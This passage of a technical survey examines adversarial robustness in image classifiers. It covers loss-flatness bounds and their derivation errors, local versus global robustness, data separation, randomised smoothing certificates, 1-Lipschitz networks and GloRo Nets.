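The factor ‖w‖² is included because the Hessian alone can be misleading. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of the layer before the last doubles every feature, and halving the last-layer weights then restores the original scores. The trace of the Hessian is now four times larger, but ‖w‖² is four times smaller, so their product is unchanged. The idea comes from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), by Henning Petzka and colleagues, and κ is a simplified version of their measure.

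Measuring only the last layer also needs justification. In a ReLU network, all the curvature starts at the loss and passes backwards through the layers, so if the Hessian is exactly zero at the last layer, it is zero at every earlier one. Walter and colleagues rely on this, and note that it fails for transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature. But a Hessian that is small rather than zero at the last layer can be large at earlier ones, because each layer's weights multiply the curvature on its way back. In their measurements on a WideResNet, a type of image network, relative sharpness peaked in the tens at the last layer, but four layers earlier it peaked above a thousand.

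### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

So far, κ describes what happens when the weights change. An attacker changes the input instead, and the central step of the argument converts one kind of change into the other.

Suppose the attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away in Euclidean distance. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, the features change by a vector of length at most Lε. Any vector is a rotated and rescaled copy of any other non-zero vector, so one can write this change as ΔAφ(x), where A is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and Δ is the length of the change divided by the length of φ(x). If the features always have norm at least r, then Δ is at most Lε/r. The new scores are

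w(φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x).

So the scores at the altered input are exactly those the original input would get if ΔwA were added to the last-layer weights. For example, take features (3, 4), which have norm 5, and a class with weights (2, 1), which scores 10. An attack that changes the features to (3.5, 4) raises the score to 11. The change has length 0.5, a tenth of the features' norm, so Δ is 0.1. A is the rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), so wA is (0.4, 2.2). Adding a tenth of that to the old weights gives (2.04, 1.22), and the original features also score 11 with these weights.

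Nothing in this step is approximate. It works for any feature extractor, however nonlinear, because L absorbs everything that happens before the last layer.

### How far the guarantee reaches

With the attack rewritten as a weight change, Walter and colleagues expand the loss in a Taylor series around w. The second-order term is at most Δ²κ/2, because the weight change has length Δ‖w‖ and no eigenvalue of this Hessian exceeds its trace. They bound everything after that by a third-order term. Replacing Δ by its maximum, Lε/r, gives their main result:

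loss increase ≤ (L²κ/2r²) · ε² + (DL⁶/24r³) · ε³,

where D is the number of last-layer weights.

The result assumes the inputs have norm at most 1, which limits the size of the features. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a norm of up to 55, so one would have to shrink the images first, and the radius would shrink with them.

It also assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights is zero at the measured example. Otherwise the Taylor series also has a first-order term. At a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient over all the examples has to be zero. For a single example, the gradient is (ŷ − y) times the features. Under cross-entropy with finite weights, this is never exactly zero, though it is tiny when the network is confident and correct.

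For a tolerated rise t in the loss, the radius is the value of ε at which the right-hand side of the bound equals t. If t is small, the classification also stays correct within this radius. At a decision boundary, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore keeps the right class as long as the loss stays below log 2 everywhere in the ball. The table uses t = 0.1, L = r = 1 and D = 100.

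| Relative sharpness κ | Guaranteed radius ε |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.253 |
| 0.1 | 0.285 |
| 0 | 0.288 |

Flattening the loss by lowering κ from 100 to 10 triples the radius. But lowering κ from 1 to 0 adds only 14%, because by then the third-order term, which doesn't contain κ, accounts for most of the bound. The radius is therefore finite even when the loss is perfectly flat at the measured point, and this is the main mathematical argument for the view that flatness protects only locally.

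The ceiling is (r/L²) · (24t/D)^(1/3), which is low for a real network. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 512 features, so D is 5,120. Even with L and r still at 1, the ceiling drops from 0.288 to 0.078. Doubling L with r fixed divides the ceiling by four. Walter and colleagues write that L is large for most realistic networks, and they don't offer the bound as a tight guarantee.

### Two errors in the derivation

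The radii in the table come from solving the bound directly. The October 2025 preprint instead reports that the radius is the sum of a term proportional to κ^(−1/3) and one proportional to 1/κ, but this result comes from an algebra error. The equation for the radius has a cubic coefficient a and a quadratic coefficient b. Dividing through by a should give a quadratic coefficient of b/a and a constant of t/a, but the preprint has a/b and t/b.

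As κ approaches zero, both terms in the reported formula grow without limit, although the next line of the same proposition gives the correct finite ceiling. The second term also grows with L², which wrongly implies that a more sensitive feature extractor makes the network safer. The conclusion still holds when the radius is solved for correctly, because the radius is then close to (r/L) · √(2t/κ) when κ is large, so it scales as κ^(−1/2), and it levels off when κ is small.

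A second, more important error is that the proof omits a factor of ‖w‖³ from the third-order term. The weight change ΔwA has length Δ‖w‖, so the second-order term contains ‖w‖², inside κ, but the proof uses a direction of length 1 in the third-order term. As a result, the published bound gives two different guarantees for the same network if we double the features and halve the last-layer weights. This leaves the network, κ and L/r unchanged but makes L⁶/r³ eight times larger.

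Without the factor ‖w‖³, the bound can fail badly. One example is a network with two input numbers and no feature extractor, so that φ(x) = x and L = 1. One class scores 100 times the first number and the other scores −100 times it, so the boundary is where the first number is zero. At the input (0.1, 0.995), which has norm 1, the network is so confident that κ is below 0.0001 and the gradient is negligible. For a change of 0.2, the published bound limits the rise in loss to 0.0013, but moving the first number from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the class and raises the loss by 20. With ‖w‖³ restored, the bound allows a rise of about 3,800, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

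The radius still levels off after the correction as long as ‖w‖ stays fixed, but the ceiling is divided by ‖w‖. For the values in the table, κ can be 10 only if ‖w‖ is above 3, because the features have norm at most 1 and the confidence factor is below 1. If ‖w‖ is 4, the corrected radii for κ = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0 are 0.066, 0.071, 0.072 and 0.072. Flatness now makes even less difference, because the third-order term dominates almost from the start.

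The corrected bound also shows how much the assumption of a zero gradient matters. With ‖w‖ = 4 and a true-class probability of 0.9 in a two-class network with the same D, κ is 2.9 and the leftover gradient adds at most 0.57ε to the bound. The radius falls from 0.070 to 0.061, so the assumption makes only a modest difference here.

### Flattening a network without retraining it

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues wanted to vary only flatness, so they multiplied all the last-layer weights of a trained network by a factor s, ranging from 0.25 to 50. This multiplies every score by s, which changes the confidence, and therefore κ, but not the predictions.

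Raising s usually lowers κ, but not always, because ‖w‖² grows as s² while the confidence factor shrinks. With two classes, κ rises until s times the original margin reaches about 2.4, then falls roughly exponentially. A well-trained network has large margins on most images, so raising s flattens the loss for most of them.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked its test images with 25 steps of PGD, each of Euclidean length 0.001. The attack was deliberately weak, and the network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly afterwards. They then measured the loss of each rescaled network along the attack's paths.

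With s = 0.5, the loss on a typical image rose from the first step. With s = 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and the place where it ends the take-off point. Across all images, the rise in loss between the start and the end of the attack shrank towards zero as s grew. The pattern was the same for three other architectures and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

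A small calculation reproduces this. Suppose there are two classes and the attack steadily lowers the original network's margin, m, from 2 at the image to 0 at a distance of 0.02. The loss at each distance is then log(1 + e^(−sm)).

| Distance moved | Original margin | Loss, s = 0.5 | Loss, s = 5 | Loss, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.00005 | about 0 |
| 0.010 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.007 | about 0 |
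| 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.022 | −0.2 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 10.0 |

At the boundary the loss is 0.69 for every s. Raising s lowers the loss on the near side and raises it on the far side, so the flat stretch widens until it nearly reaches the boundary. At s = 50 the classifier is so confident that the loss starts to rise only around the boundary itself. In the plots the rise looks no taller for s = 50 than for s = 0.5, because Walter and colleagues normalised each curve to fit on one axis.

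The corrected bound doesn't predict these results. Multiplying the weights by s multiplies ‖w‖ by s, so the largest distance the bound can guarantee shrinks as s grows, while the measured flat stretch gets wider. These findings are consistent because the bound is a lower limit on the safe distance, but the experiment supports the view for a different reason from the one the theory gives. The position of the boundary limits the basin here, and neither κ nor D includes that position.

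### Why flatter images had wider basins

Walter and colleagues found that images with a lower κ in the original network tended to have wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. They take this to support the usual belief that flatness helps, but only within a radius too small to prevent changes of class.

The margin alone can explain the correlation. If the margin falls at a similar rate around two images, the one with the larger margin is farther from the boundary. The network also classifies that image more confidently, so its κ is usually lower. Within one network, κ can therefore roughly indicate distance to the boundary without affecting it.

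If this explanation is right, the correlation should break down between networks whose margins fall at different rates, and an additional experiment in the preprint supports this. Walter and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel and repeated the measurements with a stronger attack, 50 steps of Euclidean length 0.01. They report basins about 20 times wider than in the ordinary network, but this figure is the ratio of the two attack radii, 0.5 and 0.025, so it is only a rough guide to the widths. The trace of the Hessian was similar in the two networks, at 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one.

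The network with the much wider basins was, if anything, slightly sharper. By the square-root rule, widening the guarantee 20 times through κ alone would require a κ about 400 times smaller. Walter and colleagues attribute the similar curvature to the adversarially trained network being less confident. For example, an ordinary network might have a margin of 2 that falls at a rate of 100 per unit of distance, which puts the boundary at 0.02. An adversarially trained one might have a margin of only 1 that falls at a rate of 2.5, which puts the boundary at 0.4. The confidence factor is 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.39 for the adversarially trained one, so the safer network has the higher κ (if the two norms are equal). κ depends on the margin but not on how fast the margin falls as the input changes, and adversarial training mostly affected that rate.

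An earlier version of the work, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), reported a similar result. Walter and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNets at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and saw that the training made the loss sharper around the images. They also cite Kanai and colleagues, who conclude that smoothness in input space makes the loss less flat in parameter space. These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues found, because their measure used the robust loss, while κ uses the ordinary loss and depends heavily on confidence, which adversarial training reduces.

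### Does the conclusion follow?

The rescaling experiment does show that a low κ isn't enough for robustness. For any network and any image it classifies correctly, however close to the boundary, a large enough s brings κ arbitrarily close to zero without moving the boundary. Gradient-based attacks tend to fail on the rescaled network, but only because of gradient masking.

It cannot show that flattening by training is equally ineffective. Changing s doesn't move the decision boundary, and neither does changing the single weight of the toy classifier. Training can move the boundary, as the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same paper illustrates. The input-space penalties that improved robust accuracy also acted on slopes and curvature that κ doesn't measure.

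A simpler argument for the view needs no experiment. Measurements inside a ball around x don't constrain the network outside it, so one could change the network arbitrarily just outside the ball without affecting any measurement of flatness at x. This is correct, and it applies to flatness in input space as much as in parameter space. But the argument covers every conceivable network, and training doesn't produce a random sample of those. Trained networks may well be smoother between and beyond the training examples than flatness at x guarantees, though it takes experiments to find out whether they are.

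Walter and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they say "the loss needs to curve sharply away from the data manifold" for a network to stay robust beyond a local neighbourhood. The data manifold is the part of input space where realistic inputs lie. The abstract of the ICLR version repeats the claim, but no proposition in the October 2025 preprint proves it. The evidence for it is the sudden rise in the rescaled networks.

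Whether this view is true depends on whether the loss has to stay nearly constant or only the predicted class has to stay the same. Suppose the decision boundary is at distance 1 from an image. If the loss must stay below 0.1 up to a distance of 0.9, it has to climb to at least 0.69 over the remaining 0.1, at an average slope of about 6. The closer to the boundary the loss has to stay flat, the more sharply it has to rise at the end. But if robustness only requires the class to stay the same, the loss can climb evenly from 0 to 0.69 over the whole distance, without curving at all, and the class still won't change before the boundary.

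In the 2024 version, Walter and colleagues concluded from the same bound that a robust model needs both flatness and a low global Lipschitz constant, though they acknowledged that continuing to lower that constant reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the later version, they instead call for new measures of flatness that separate the sensitivity of the feature extractor from the confidence of the last layer.

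The bound can use a local Lipschitz constant instead of the global constant L. The conversion from inputs to weights uses L only to bound the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), where x′ is within ε of x, so a bound on the feature extractor's sensitivity within ε of x is enough. L also limits the size of the features, but their norm at x and the same local bound can do this directly. The 2024 paper suggests using local Lipschitz constants to make the result more practical. The guarantee at each input would then depend only on how the network behaves near that input.

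## The view that local robustness is the right aim

There are three arguments for settling for local robustness, where the guarantee at each input depends only on how the network behaves near that input. No useful classifier can be robust at every input, the inputs that people actually meet seem to lie far from inputs of other classes, and a system can check each new input as it arrives. These are reasons to accept protection at only some inputs, but an attacker who can move farther than the protected radius is still a problem for this view.

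### Somewhere the label flips

A classifier that uses at least two classes on real-valued inputs cannot be strictly globally robust for any ε above zero, however small. A straight line between two inputs of different classes can be divided into steps shorter than ε. Since the class differs between the two ends of the line, it must change during at least one step. The ends of that step are less than ε apart but have different classes, which violates strict global robustness.

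Izza and Marques-Silva prove the impossibility this way, by looking for the point on the line where the label flips. They also draw the stronger conclusion that the classifier isn't locally robust at that point for any radius, because every ball around it contains both classes. The walk needs a path of inputs, but the path can have small gaps. For images with 256 brightness levels, the argument works as soon as ε is at least one level.

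In the version they published in 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva searched for such pairs in trained networks. They gave a solver two copies of a network and had it look for two inputs that differ by at most ε in each coordinate and receive different classes. For three networks, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs, the solver found a pair at every radius tried, down to 0.001, in under a minute. For two convolutional networks, it ran out of time after an hour. The search did not require the inputs to look like digits or signs.

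Ordinary testing can easily miss the point where a classifier's prediction flips. In one linear classifier with five training inputs, the boundary is at 0.69459 and the nearest training input is at 0.7, about 0.0054 away. Local checks at the training inputs therefore all pass for any radius smaller than that, but a check at 0.69459 would fail for every radius.

### Which inputs should count

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that local checks at sampled inputs prove little. In the 2023 version of their paper, they write that when a verification competition samples inputs from a dataset and reports that a network is robust, the result is "necessarily incorrect". In the 2025 version, they call such experiments inconclusive, which is fairer. A competition like this cannot show that a network is robust everywhere, since no useful network is. But local robustness is a property of one input, and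 a proof that the class stays fixed around 0.7 remains valid whatever the classifier does at 0.69459.

Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that nobody can certify a useful classifier, but this depends largely on how one reads a definition they take from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Under that definition, a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily guarantee, for any input, that the prediction is constant within "some set" around that input. Izza and Marques-Silva read the set as a ball of the same radius at every input, and no useful classifier can meet that requirement. If the radius may vary, it can shrink towards zero near the boundary, and only inputs exactly on the boundary get no ball.

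Defenders of local robustness conclude from the impossibility proof that only inputs that occur should count. The label has to change somewhere on the straight line from a photograph of a ship to a photograph of a deer, but the line runs through faint double exposures of the two, and a change among those harms nobody. On this view, sampled checks estimate how often a real input lies too close to a boundary. In the example with one input number, the inputs that fail at radius 0.005 form a strip 0.01 wide. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 1% of them, and a hundred random checks would all pass about 37% of the time. Passing every check therefore doesn't prove that no input fails, but it is good evidence that few do.

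Izza and Marques-Silva reply that people have to infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny fraction of the input space, and may get it wrong. They add that the distribution can drift after deployment, and that unlikely inputs can still occur. Finally, they argue that verification tools are inconsistent, because a tool that checks the ball around a photograph treats every point in the ball as possible, however unnatural. If only natural inputs count, that should be true inside the ball too.

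The charge of inconsistency seems to me the weakest of these. In the usual attack, the attacker chooses the change but not the original input, so it makes sense to draw the originals from a distribution and still allow every change within ε. The reply about unlikely inputs is stronger when the attacker also chooses the original. A spammer with a thousand messages needs only one close to the boundary. If robust accuracy on such messages is 95%, about fifty of the thousand can get past the filter with a change within ε.

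### How far apart real classes are

The impossibility proof no longer applies if only inputs that occur count and the walk from one class to another has to cross a gap wider than ε. Yang and colleagues measured this gap. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, so that balls of radius r around them don't overlap.

They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). The last column gives half the smallest training distance, the largest radius that the separation allows.

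| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Radius allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The allowed radius is larger than the usual ε on every dataset, though only 50% larger on SVHN. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and very noisy images.

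They then prove that on r-separated data, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to radius r. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the smallest value. (In this construction low scores win.) Suppose x belongs to class y. Then f for class y is 0, and f for every other class is at least 2. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so after a move of less than r, the value for class y is still below 1 and all the others are still above 1. The prediction hasn't changed.

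In the earlier example with five training numbers, class 0 contains 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and class 1 contains 0.7 and 1, so the gap between the classes is 0.3 and r is 0.15. The distance-based classifier puts the boundary in the middle of the gap, at 0.55, and protects all five inputs to a radius of 0.15, compared with 0.0054 for the linear classifier.

The score can also change abruptly inside the gap. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a function with one training input at 0, another at 1, and a sudden jump halfway between. The function has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope at the jump is infinite, yet its output doesn't change within 0.5 of either training input. Walter and colleagues had presented a sharp rise in the loss away from the data as a requirement for robustness. A defender of local robustness can accept such a rise if no input ever falls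 where it occurs.

### From existence to training

Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, while the theorem covers every input the distribution can produce. Larger samples might contain closer pairs. They infer only that such pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, which would still allow high accuracy and robustness there.

Results are more mixed outside curated image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied the same idea to thirteen other datasets. Eight were fully separated, but the other five contained examples with very similar features and different labels. With up to 17% of the examples removed, eleven of the thirteen counted as separated, but the threshold for r was only 0.00001. A separation that small guarantees a robust classifier only at an equally small radius.

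Whether classes are separated also depends on the radius chosen. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) describes a defence whose claimed radius on MNIST was much larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of another class. Within that radius, an attacker could often replace an image of one digit with a real image of another.

The theorem does weaken one argument against robustness. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed data on which any highly accurate classifier must have low robust accuracy, and suggested that accuracy and robustness conflict. Most of the features in that data come from one of two bell curves, depending on the class. Yang and colleagues reply that the two curves overlap, so the classes aren't separated, and that the result holds only if ε is at least as large as the distance between the curves' means.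 On the image data they measured, ε is well below the distance between the classes.

A proof that a good classifier exists doesn't show that training will find it. The distance-based classifier requires the complete set of inputs in each class. With only a training set, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example and can easily be wrong on new inputs. Yang and colleagues built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, as a proof of concept, but ordinary training procedures fell well short. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 84.7% of unaltered test images correctly, and 52.3% under ten steps of PGD at radius 0.031, although the measured separation between classes is large enough to allow 100% at that radius. They attribute the gap to the training methods, which produce networks whose outputs change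 too sharply near the data or that do much better on training images than on new ones.

Part of the difficulty may be the amount of data required. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers linear classifiers on data that a robust linear classifier could separate perfectly. For the distributions it studies, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the dimension of the input, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension. So even when a robust linear classifier exists, learning it can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

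### Certifying each input as it arrives

The separation of a dataset, like a robust accuracy figure, is informative about future inputs only if they resemble the measured ones. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) uses the term "offline certification" for the usual practice of certifying a test set. In online certification, the system instead tries to certify each input when it arrives. If it can't, it abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a human operator.

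This deals with the worry about drifting distributions, because the certificate applies to the input at hand, wherever it came from. It also deals with inputs like 0.69459, which get no certificate. But certificates are hard to compute for large networks. The guarantee from the margin and the slope needs a bound on the slope throughout a ball, and Cohen and colleagues note that computing the local Lipschitz constant is intractable for general networks.

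Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. Start with any network f. To classify x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, record the class that f assigns to the noisy copy, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy. Suppose f assigns class A with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g predicts A at every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

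R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0 for a p_A of 0.5, 0.64 for 0.9, and 1.16 for 0.99.

The proof bounds how far a move of length d can lower the probability of A. Moving x also moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how fast the probability can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that it falls fastest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case it drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. If p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the probability is still at least 0.61 after a move of 0.5, and it can't reach one half until the move is 0.64 long. Since this is the worst case over all possible networks, the guarantee requires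 no knowledge of the slopes of f.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, and abstain if the bound isn't above one half. The chance that a reported radius is too large is at most 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius they can certify, which is about 3.8σ when all 100,000 agree. On 2019 hardware, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, which is slow for a system that has to certify every input.

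On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images as correct to a radius of 0.5, 37% to a radius of 1, and 12% to a radius of 3, choosing the best noise level for each radius. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at the noise level chosen for radius 0.5 to 44% at the one chosen for radius 3.

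### When the arriving input has already been altered

A deployed system has access only to the input it receives, which an attacker may have altered, so the certificate describes a ball around that input. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, explain why this is still useful. If an attacker changes an input's predicted class by moving it at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered input and is classified differently, so the altered input cannot receive a certificate of radius ε. A check at that radius therefore flags every successful attack up to that size, along with some unaltered inputs near a decision boundary.

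When the check succeeds, the system gives the same answer it would have given for the original input. The answer may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original too. Lorenz and colleagues go too far when they write that a certificate guarantees that nobody manipulated the input, since someone may have altered it without changing its class.

An attacker who can move an input farther than ε can obtain a certificate for the wrong class. In the toy classifier, where the sign of the input decides the class, an attacker could move the input from 1 to −0.5. The class boundary is then 0.5 away, so the wrong answer passes a check at radius 0.3. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this their main objection to how researchers present certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the class doesn't change, and both clean and attacked inputs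 can have one. They also describe a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 for every input, however inaccurate the classifier is.

Attacks of this kind exist for real networks. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) changes images in ways that are large in the usual norms but hard to see, and obtains wrong labels that carry strong certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius of the wrong class around the altered input. These attacks are consistent with the certificates, but they violate the assumption that the attacker can move only a short distance. No calculation on the network can verify that assumption, because it is about the attacker.

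The norm matters for the same reason. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection a certificate in one norm gives in another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker can change all of them, a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to about a third of one brightness level each. Rotating an image slightly can move it far outside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences.

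Even a bounded attacker can stop the system from answering. Under randomised smoothing, moving an input by d can reduce its radius by as much as d. Suppose the attacker can move an input by up to 0.5, and the system answers only when the input it receives has a radius of at least 0.5. An attacker could then reduce a clean image's radius from 0.7 to 0.2, and the system would abstain even though the image's class hasn't changed. The clean image needs a radius of at least 1, twice the attacker's limit, to guarantee an answer. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the share of images with a large enough radius falls from 49% at 0.5 to 37% at 1.

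The radius can't fall by more than d because of a result that Cohen and colleagues cite. If p(x) is the probability that f assigns a given class to a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) never changes faster than 1/σ anywhere. With two classes, dividing its value at x by this slope gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. Smoothing therefore also divides a margin by a slope bound that holds across the whole input space. So does the distance-based classifier, since the distance to a fixed set never changes faster than the input moves, even far from the data. Both constructions support the case for local robustness, and their local guarantees come from these global bounds.

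## The view that sensitivity should be bounded everywhere

Randomised smoothing gets its global bound by averaging over noise, which requires thousands of noisy copies of each input. One can also build the bound into the network, so that its Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is known in advance. On this view, training should limit how fast the scores can change anywhere, rather than flatten the network around chosen inputs.

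### Multiplying the layers

A network applies its layers in sequence, and each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. If one layer at most triples distances and the next at most doubles them, together they stretch distances at most sixfold. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the largest stretch in Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm. ReLU never stretches a distance, so its factor is 1. The product of the layers' factors is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for every input, including random noise.

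Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a global slope bound gives a certificate at every input. The safe distance is again the margin divided by the slope bound, but it is no longer capped at R, because the bound holds everywhere rather than only inside a ball. Every input that doesn't lie exactly on a decision boundary gets a radius above zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether an input resembles the training data, which removes one sense in which protection can be "only local". Protection is still local in the other sense, because the radius is finite and an attacker who can move the input farther may still change its class.

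The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the true constant, because different layers can stretch in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first input number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, and the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million. On an ordinary MNIST network, Leino and colleagues found a product bound of 54,000, while the steepest slope they could find by searching was about 140. With a margin of 10, the product bound certifies a distance of only 0.0002.

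### Layers that keep distances

The product is a much tighter bound if every layer is orthogonal, which means it rotates or reflects its input and leaves all distances unchanged. All the singular values are then 1, and so is their product. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 are called 1-Lipschitz.

One way to keep weight matrices close to orthogonal is to add a penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, but it competes with the classification loss, so W usually ends up only near an orthogonal matrix. Another way is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and have the network use a matrix computed from it, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and entries t and −t off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t for any value of t that training produces.

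The third way is to start from an orthogonal matrix and make every training step a small rotation of it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion weights, nearly twice as many as the largest earlier network in their comparison. Because each rotation is small, a few terms of a series closely approximate the matrix exponential that produces it, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

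ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it replaces all negative numbers with zero, so it can shrink distances greatly. A network that must not stretch distances can't make up for this loss later, so many Lipschitz networks use MinMax units, which only sort their inputs in pairs. It is harder to preserve distances with convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and Fredrikson's team proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, keeps all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some of its features and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

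Attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Lipschitz substitutes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Someone who wants a global bound by design therefore can't use the unmodified Swin Transformer that did so well with a simple gradient penalty.

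A known Lipschitz constant is also not enough by itself. A 1-Lipschitz network not trained for large margins gives correct certificates, but their radii are close to zero. Training has to raise the margins while the constant stays fixed, for example with a loss that is positive whenever the margin is too small to certify radius ε.

### GloRo Nets

The GloRo Nets of Leino and colleagues ("GloRo" is short for "globally robust") use the product bound in training as well as in certification. Suppose the network's highest score is yⱼ, for class j, and Kᵢ bounds the slope of class i's score over all inputs. Within a distance of ε, class j's score can fall by at most Kⱼε and a rival's can rise by at most Kᵢε. The GloRo Net adds a refusal class, whose score is

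max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

This is the highest score any class other than j would have if it gained as much on j as possible. The network predicts j only if yⱼ is higher, and otherwise abstains.

For example, suppose three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1, each with a slope bound of 2. At ε = 0.3, the refusal score is 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, so the network returns the first class. At ε = 0.6, the refusal score is 5.4, so the network refuses. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the slope of each gap between two scores directly, because two scores rarely change in opposite directions at their maximum rates.

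Whenever the network assigns a class instead of refusing, the underlying classifier is locally robust at that input with radius ε. Two inputs assigned different classes are therefore more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it both classes. So a GloRo Net that checks radius ε/2 is globally robust with refusal at radius ε.

Training needs almost no changes. Refusal is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy penalizes it like any other mistake. To reduce the loss, the network has to increase its margins or reduce its slope bounds. The best results came from a variant that gives separate weights to predicting the right class and to having the refusal class change the output as little as possible.

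The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) searches for certified inputs whose guarantee fails because of rounding. In three normally trained networks of this kind, the search found such inputs only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, it refuted no certificates for test images. Murray then altered an MNIST network by adding a million to every unit of its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. On CIFAR-10, the same change invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The slope bound alone is therefore not reliable for a network from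 an untrusted source, though the problem matters little when the developer is honest.

### Refusal in the toy classifier

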